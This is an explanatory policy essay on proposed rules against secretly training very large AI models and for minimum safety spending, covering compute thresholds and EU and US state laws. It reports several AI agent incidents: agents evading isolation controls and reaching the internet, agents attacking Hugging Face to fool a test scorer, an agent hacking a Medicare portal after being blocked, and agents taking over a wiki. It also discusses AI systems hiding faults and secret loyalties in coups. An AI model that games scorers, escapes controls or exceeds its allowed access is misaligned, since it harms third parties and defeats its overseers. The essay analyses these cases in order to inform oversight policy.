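# Bans on secretly training very large AI models and on underfunding safety

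## What would the two rules forbid?

Of two proposed rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, one would ban secretly training very large AI models and the other would set a legal minimum for spending on AI safety. An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a great many numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts bit by bit during training as it works through an enormous amount of text and other data. Training at the largest scale usually takes months, and only a handful of frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others) can pay for it. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of a new leading model when its maker announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

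Under the ban on secret training, a company that trains a model above a certain size must tell an authority. Suppose a developer trains a model three times that size without filing a notice, then uses it to work on its own engineers' code and never sells access. The developer has broken the rule even if the model is harmless. It could have trained the same model lawfully by filing the notice.

A minimum safety share would require a developer to put a set fraction of its compute, budget or staff into safety research, meaning work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Suppose the required share is 5 per cent of compute, and a company uses 100 units in one year, 5 of them on safety. The next year it uses 500 units, but its safety team still gets 5. (Five-fold growth is realistic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gave that as the yearly growth in training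 compute for frontier language models since 2020, in figures it updated in November 2026.) The safety share has fallen to 1 per cent, so the company is in breach even though nobody cut the safety team's allocation. To comply, it must give safety 20 more units or grow more slowly. A rule that sets only the share would not ensure that the research is good or that the resulting model is safe.

### How large is "very large"?

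US and EU lawmakers have measured a model's size by its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines this as the total number of operations a computer performs to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

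Engineers can estimate the total before a run begins with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the network. As each token passes through, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations; working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, so 4 more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. Half the parameters and twice the tokens would give the same total. (In designs that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

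The other method is to count chips and hours. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in a large run reach perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, so 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 100,000 A100s three months. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a later Nvidia chip. A single run using the whole site, at the same 40 per cent and in low-precision arithmetic, would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day. This is a calculation, and no company has reported such a run, but it shows that a run of that size no longer has to take months, though it still requires very expensive hardware.

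Companies keep adjusting a model after the main training run, and it is unsettled whether that work counts toward the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving it out, partly because it usually took about 1 per cent of the compute of the main run, and partly because companies repeat it many times on the same model. A recital of the EU AI Act counts it. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that follows the main run. This weakens the 2024 case for leaving the later work out.

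### Why compute stands in for danger

Lawmakers would rather measure a model's dangerous abilities directly, but Belfield explains that these are often discovered only after training, or even after release. By then, a thief may already have copied the model. The developer can, however, calculate the amount of compute before training starts.

Compute is linked to danger through scaling laws: as training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and lower error tends to bring more abilities. Some of those abilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. Heim and Koessler add that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. More compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold can spare small firms.

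Regulating compute is also attractive for a practical reason. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects kept in large buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute easier for a government to detect, measure and withhold. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

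Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, as Heim and Koessler say. They want a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer inspection, with safeguards chosen after later tests. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how loose the link can be. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

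### Which models are over the line

The two thresholds that come up most are 10^25 FLOP, from the EU AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, from a US executive order of 2023. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25. Some of its estimates:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | High precision |
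| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | High precision |

Only Grok-3 can be said with any confidence to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 likely used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider could not tell whether a 10^26 rule applied to it. When a company publishes too little, Epoch often infers compute from test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

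In September 2024, Belfield could still treat 10^26 FLOP as larger than any training run so far. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above that threshold in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so papers from early 2025 that say no model has passed it are out of date. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The list of 33 ends in mid-2025, so it includes none of the leading models of 2026.

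Epoch also counts only public models. It reasonably thinks these probably include the largest models of any period, but a training run that stayed secret would not be on its list.

### From publication to prohibition

A legislature can attach lighter or heavier duties to a threshold. The lightest is publication, which requires the developer to post a safety plan or a summary of test results for anyone to read. Notification requires the developer to tell an authority about the run or the model, but not to get its consent. The US order of 2023 required notification above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the EU AI Act requires it above 10^25. Registration is slightly stricter, since the developer must put itself or its model on an official list, keep the entry current, and stay out of the business if it is not on the list. Under a permit rule, the developer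 may not begin (or may not release) until the authority agrees. A prohibition bans the activity outright, with no way to apply for permission.

Belfield imagines a country adding requirements over several years. Companies would first give notice of planned training runs, then submit a risk assessment with the notice, and perhaps one day wait for approval, as others already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

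Secret training makes sense as an offence only under rules that require notification, registration or a permit, because a developer can break those rules by staying silent. A developer with only a duty to publish may not have to disclose anything until the model is finished, and a prohibition makes the training run illegal whether or not the developer hides it.

Real bills mix these. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

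Prison is the mark of a criminal penalty. In the United States and other common-law countries, a civil penalty is usually a sum of money, often with a court order to comply. The authority normally has to show only that the breach was more likely than not, and in most cases the company pays. In a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for serious offences generally includes what the defendant knew or intended. The result is a conviction, and individuals can go to jail. Criminal courts impose fines too, so the size of the bill does not separate the two. (The administrative fines of European regulators sit closer to the civil kind.)

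The choice between criminal and civil penalties matters for companies this rich. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each and then tens of billions, and a company with that budget could treat a fine of a few million as an ordinary expense. A jail term would be harder to dismiss because an executive cannot pass it on to shareholders. But criminal cases require a higher standard of proof, so prosecutors would lose some that a civil regulator would win. Belfield also describes sanctions that would stop the training itself, in which the authority halts the undeclared run or cuts the company off from the advanced chips it needs for the next one.

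### Safety research and capability research

Unlike the ban on secret training, a minimum safety share requires a distinction between safety research and capability research. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more able. A clear example is the many experiments developers run to learn which training recipe gives the strongest model before they commit to a long and costly run. A clear example of safety research is building a test for whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that people are watching. The test doesn't make any model more capable, and a developer that skipped it could still sell the same product.

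The disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests and do what users mean, which sounds like safety work, but it also makes models far more useful. Heim and Koessler list it among the steps after the main training run that can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If all of it counted as safety research, a developer might meet its legally required share of safety spending through its usual product development.

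Some spending fits neither heading, such as the compute used to answer customers' questions. Safety work can also be done on things other than the model. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes incentives that would apply if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Developers would then shift resources into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer, which for IFP can include strengthening society's resilience. A statute would have to specify whether a developer's spending on better defences for hospitals or power grids counts as safety research.

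### How the rules depend on each other

A regulator cannot check safety spending on a project it does not know about. Suppose a developer reports 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety, which meets a 5 per cent minimum. If it has hidden another run of 100 units, none of them for safety, the true share is 2.5 per cent, even though every figure it reported is accurate.

Disclosure alone doesn't make companies spend money on safety, since a developer could file every notice on time and have no safety team. Heim and Koessler give compute thresholds two main purposes, which are to let regulators see the risks and to make companies invest properly in understanding them. The two proposed rules match these purposes fairly well. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar distinction between visibility, the ability to track who is building what, and allocation, the ability to steer resources towards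 some kinds of AI work and away from others.

Still, a regulator notified only that a training run exists would know where to send an auditor but very little about what the auditor would find, including how the company divides its compute. A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the limits on outside scrutiny even at companies that had agreed to it. METR had to tie each question to a specific risk, could not ask for a detailed description of the training process, and had to accept whatever the companies chose to redact. The post proposes opening nearly all frontier research to outsiders, which it says would make checking compliance with a rule on development "almost trivial". It concedes that this would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and that a narrower system of outside auditing is more likely.

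A legislature could also pass either rule without the other. The EU AI Act already has a notification duty but sets no minimum safety share. A government could instead impose a minimum share on the few well-known developers and accept that it was checking only the projects they declared. The ban would apply to a single training run and the minimum share to a company's accounts over a year, so the two rules need not have the same threshold or regulator. Somebody who thinks most safety research ends up making models stronger might support the notification duty and oppose the minimum share, while somebody who worries that government files will leak might take the opposite position.

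## Why might secret development be dangerous in itself?

A ban on secret training would apply even to a harmless model, so its supporters have to explain why secrecy is wrong in itself. Most of their reasons start from the fact that developers use their best models inside the company before selling them, and for a time few people outside know what those models can do.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), found limited public evidence of how long this internal deployment lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 blog post from AI Futures Project, gives three to nine months as a guess at the usual delay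 between a new ability and its announcement.

### Harm before release

The simplest argument is that a model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it, if it is capable enough and has weaker safeguards than a product would. Stix and colleagues give several reasons to expect weaker safeguards. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so engineers have a motive to go without them. Developers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. And a fault in an internal tool may never become public, so it threatens a company's reputation less than a fault in a product. The internal model may also have access that customers' copies lack, such as permission to change the company's code or run experiments on its chips. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was speculative.

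A real case occurred in May and June 2026, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models got around controls meant to keep them offline and isolated from each other. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note for others in an internal software store. On 26 May, another found a way onto the internet through the same store.

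In July OpenAI gave one of these models, which it calls Internal Model 1, a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Between 11 and 13 July, agents working on the test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the records. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

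OpenAI did not know any of this was happening to Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

A model that no customer could use did real damage while under fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its products. Some of the misbehaviour began during training, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late.

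It is less clear that a notification duty would have helped. If OpenAI had told a US agency about Internal Model 1 in May, the agency would have known that the model existed, but not that agents were getting online. An OpenAI team had seen signs of that in late May, yet the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing. At best, the agency could have asked early on how OpenAI kept its test models isolated. After 16 July, a list of unreleased models with strong hacking skills might have shortened the four-day search for the source.

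A breach in Australia did far less damage, but OpenAI took much longer to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent running on an unreleased model was researching medical spending for an internal test. It hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after being blocked from some of the information there. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

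Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox that takes security tips from the public. The article takes these dates from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

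None of these accounts alleges that OpenAI hid a large model from an authority it had a duty to tell. The public did not know about Internal Model 1, but keeping a research model private is ordinary practice. In the Australian case OpenAI was late in reporting an incident, and a duty to report incidents would address that more directly than a duty to report training runs. (The United States had no general duty of that kind either, according to a September 2026 explainer from CNA.)

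An incident on a German wiki comes closer to concealment. A swarm of OpenAI agents took over the site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the claim about executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI's leaders hid an incident, though not a model. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI conceded its disclosure practices had to expand and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

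### When the hidden model does the research

Stix and colleagues worry that three to nine months of secrecy will matter much more once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. A developer would then use its best model to build the next one, which would be better at building its successor, and so on. Using the model might become worth more than selling access to it. The developer would also have a motive to keep the model secret, because releasing it would give rivals access to the same tool.

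Keeping a model secret leaves outsiders further behind if the model speeds up research. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and research continues at its usual pace, outsiders are six months behind. If the model makes research four times as fast, the developer does work in those six months that would take two years at the usual pace, and regulators are two years behind on what the technology can do.

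The multiplier is uncertain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff became on average four times as productive with a model called Mythos Preview. That is a company's figure for its own staff, and more productive staff do not make research as a whole four times as fast if experiments still have to wait for chips. The argument also assumes that one developer is ahead of all its rivals. If four rivals have similar models in-house, each learns something about the others from its own progress, and none gets two years ahead of the rest, though the public and the government may still fall behind all four.

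AI Futures Project's post focuses more on who gets to judge whether the hidden system is safe. It is about AGI, a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The writer expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for longer than usual because it fears a public backlash, rivals and a forced shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to act on. Some faults would lead the system to hide them from its makers. The writer thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that its owners believe is safe.

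That forecast comes from one writer, who admits to not being confident in the argument. But there is direct evidence for its central assumption, that outsiders find things insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and found ways round them, which the companies then worked to close. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outside scrutiny depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May.

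### A few people with sole use of it

Anyone who wants to seize a government by force needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. Davidson (2025) argues in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. AI systems could replace the people who might refuse. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. A small group might also keep sole access to an AI system better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and use it to build up power until a coup was possible.

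Secrecy makes hidden loyalties and exclusive access easier to maintain. Nobody can check a system for hidden loyalties or ask for access to it without knowing that it exists. Davidson's remedies include auditing systems for secret loyalties and sharing frontier systems among several parties.

The argument rests on three demanding premises: AI must surpass top experts in the fields that matter for taking power, one project must be well ahead of the others, and somebody in charge of that project must be willing to try to take power. The incidents of 2026 do not test these premises, because no person directed the agents, which were pursuing a test score. But the potential harm is so large that even a low probability could justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as giving notice.

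But it matters who receives the notice. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage one. AI Futures Project's post describes how they might become allies. A company chief who hadn't told the president about the project would risk a shutdown if an employee spoke out. If the chief had already told the president, and argued that the technology had to be kept from China, the president would see the employee as a traitor. A law that required notice only to the executive branch would do nothing to prevent this. A legislative committee or an independent agency would also have to be notified.

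### Rivals who cannot see each other

The last argument is that a developer that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume they are ahead and cut its testing short to catch up. The argument holds only if developers overestimate hidden rivals more often than they underestimate them, and can work faster than they already do.

There are good reasons to doubt that secrecy worsens the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Stix and colleagues also think that companies might "cool" the race by keeping their best systems, and news of them, to themselves. One AI Futures Project writer used to oppose openness because it would speed up rivals, but now thinks they will go nearly as fast anyway. If so, openness would do little harm, but secrecy would also do little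 to worsen the race.

Visibility is more clearly useful when developers want to slow down together. A company that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping a promise to hold back a training run is unlikely to hold back its own. Some authority has to be able to check, and a register of large runs would give it a place to start.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

Opponents reply that announcing a project shows thieves where to look and rivals what is possible, and gives away trade secrets. These are strong objections to publication. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, accept that details of a company's compute could reveal a new training run long before release, and that details of its safeguards could help attackers, or the model itself, get round them.

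They are much weaker against a confidential notice. A company would only need to tell the regulator its name, the data centre, the expected compute and the dates before starting a large run. The notice would not contain the training method or the model's weights, which are the parameter values a thief would need to copy the model. A rival would learn nothing unless the notice leaked, and then only that the run existed and roughly how big it was.

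For models already in use inside a company, Charnock and colleagues propose splitting the information between a confidential channel and a public one:

| Information | To regulators or trusted outsiders | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| How the model is related to models on sale | At once | After a short delay |
| How compute is divided between internal and public models | Detailed figures, if a summary would not do or might fuel a race | A general summary |
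| What work the model does, and with how much supervision | The specific steps and degree of independence | A general description, such as "coding" |

They concede that this does not remove the worry that a regulator may dislike what it reads. That is a real drawback for a company, but the law is meant to make it possible.

Theft is a more serious concern, since spies could target the regulator's files too. But keeping the government uninformed does not keep spies out of the company. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A government that knows about a training run can help protect it. Stix and colleagues suggest giving companies better security and access to energy in return for telling the government about their internal systems.

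Confidential notice is less useful if the office that receives it is slow to read it or pass it on. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Notice also gives a few officials something to act on but does not bring in the thousands of outside researchers who, AI Futures Project's post argues, should examine the system. The post proposes a middle course, in which the developer keeps the weights secure but the public knows what the latest systems can do and can read and criticise the developer's case that they are safe. Some of the objections to publication would still apply, mainly that it could spur rivals. The post plays that down because China would probably learn the facts by spying anyway, but this argument is weaker for competing American companies, which presumably spy on each other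 less effectively than a state does.

### Secret projects run by governments

A government may want a classified AI project, for instance to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. Publishing the project's abilities would warn the enemy, so a law on secret training would probably exempt the project or let it report in secret. Stix and colleagues write about companies, but they note that many of their concerns would remain if a company merged with a government project. The system could still escape control, and still only a few people would be able to use it.

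The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. According to AI Futures Project's post, the project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, which was supposed to oversee the spending, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money. The secrecy worked on Congress, but Soviet spies found out about the project anyway.

A government project can be overseen without being public. Its managers could report to cleared members of the legislature, or to an inspector who does not answer to them. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or technology company. More than one government would then know what the project was building, though the details could stay classified. Exempting government projects without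 any of these arrangements would leave the danger of a coup largely unchanged, because a head of state could do in a government laboratory what the law forbids companies to do in theirs.

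## What must developers already disclose about large training runs?

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a company starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has annual revenue of $2 billion and offices in California, New York, Illinois and Dublin. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 FLOP after four days and 10^26 FLOP on about 10 January. Training ends on 31 March 2027, and from April the company's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. No customer ever gets access.

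Four laws might apply to a large training run: the EU AI Act, and one law each in California, New York and Illinois. None clearly requires the developer to tell anyone that the run has begun. The state laws require it to send officials some information, but most of that concerns the company itself or its risk assessments, and some isn't due until months later.

### Europe's two-week notice

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to give notice of a training run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the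 threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but it must still give notice.

A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) adds that companies can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A company planning a run at thirty times the threshold knows this before training starts. Even if the two-week notice period began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the notice would be due by about 19 December.

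Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules intentionally or through negligence. For the imagined company, 3 per cent is $60 million. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that ignores its requests for documents or gives it misleading answers.

All this applies only if the company is a provider, meaning here that it places the model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the imagined company kept the model in California and never offered it to Europeans, it would have no obligations to the Commission. A company that had not yet decided whether to sell the model could plausibly say it was still doing research.

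If engineers in the Dublin office used the model every day, the Commission could argue that the company should have given notice. Using an AI system for one's own purposes inside the EU can count as "putting it into service", and another recital treats a model as placed on the market when its maker builds it into a system that it puts into service. That recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The company could reply that recitals only help to interpret the law and that the articles themselves are about the market. It probably has the better argument while the model is still in training, but a weaker one once the Irish staff rely on the model for their work.

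### Three similar state laws

The American laws have smaller penalties, but they explicitly address internal use. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says they look intentionally coordinated, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final form of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July.

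The statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles for these states the dispute over whether to count work done after the main run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The imagined company therefore qualifies as a large frontier developer in California on 1 December, forty days before training has used 10^26 operations.

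The table compares the duties that matter most for a model kept inside the company. It draws on the text of SB 53 in the AI law archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the RAISE Act amendment printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and Illinois SB 315, officially titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
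|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Register of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
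| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty for most breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

All these penalties are civil, and the larger ones apply only to large frontier developers. A company that commits several violations could owe more than the figures in the table. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, notes that the state laws do not clearly cap the daily penalty for a continuing breach.

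The table omits the transparency report that each law requires a frontier developer to publish on a new model. A large developer must also include its risk assessments in the report and say how far outsiders took part in them. But the report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Staff do not count as a third party, so the imagined company could use its model for years without publishing a report on it.

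### What California would hear

Under SB 53, the company must already have a published safety framework that sets out how it finds and limits catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must cover models that only employees use. The company must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally, though SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". It must also follow its framework or face a penalty.

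None of this requires the company to mention a particular run. An established developer would have published its framework long before December and could apply it unchanged to the new model. If this were the company's first frontier model, a new framework on its website would be a clue, but the company would still not have to disclose the run's size, location or start date.

The quarterly summary is more likely to reveal the model. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is confidential, and the public cannot get it through a records request. The statute does not specify what the summary must contain, such as the model's name or training compute. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Failing to make one might breach the company's own framework, but the office could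 not notice the breach unless it knew about the model.

Incident reports are even less likely to reveal an internal model. Besides major disasters, SB 53's definition of an incident covers loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A regulator could argue that the Hugging Face attack met this last part of the definition, and OpenAI could answer that evading a network restriction isn't necessarily deception. The 15-day reporting deadline would not have brought the news any sooner, because it runs from discovery and OpenAI went public the day after it traced the attack to its own test. The much smaller Medicare breach seems even less likely to meet the definition.

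Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expected enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the law protects) and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough."

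A year later, there is little evidence that the group was wrong. SB 53 has been in force since January, but so far the state has relied mainly on trust in the companies. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual report until 2027, and that report will give only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, still treat some basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They support the law's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while officials check their claims, and call it a critical first step. But they write that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets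 enough information on serious incidents.

California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Outsiders often cannot verify it at present, and Claude Opus 4 is one example.

### A register of companies

New York's law reads more like a ban on secret development. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Because the section covers developing a model as well as deploying it, the imagined company has to register a month after its run begins, even if it keeps the model in-house.

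The statement, however, identifies only the company, not the run. It must give the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Illinois requires nearly the same statement from the same date. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The lists could reveal a frontier developer that officials had never heard of, but a company already listed can begin more runs without adding anything to its statement.

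A company that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day in each state, after notice and a hearing. Failing to register in both states for a full year would cost $730,000, about 0.04 per cent of the imagined company's revenue. Companies might also contest the penalties because both penalty clauses refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't use it. But the state is preparing to enforce the Act more generally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

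The register may become more useful because New York's law lets the regulator ask for more information. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the scheme. Another section lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use these powers to require notice of each planned training run without a new law. A developer might challenge that in court, arguing that the legislature listed owners and addresses but never mentioned runs.

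Until then, the first information about the model itself would probably come in a summary of a risk assessment. Under the department's guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review. If the company assesses the model in March, before the engineers start to rely on it, New York should have the summary by 30 April, when the run would have been over for a month.

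Illinois may find out more from its audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor who asked for the risk assessment of every frontier model in use would have a good chance of finding the imagined company's model, although the run would have ended at least nine months earlier. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that the three state laws will work as a national standard,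 since the big developers operate in all three states and nationwide.

That prediction depends on the laws surviving. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The draft federal bill that the Future of Privacy Forum examines would also block state rules on model development for three years.

### What the federal government gave up and what it kept

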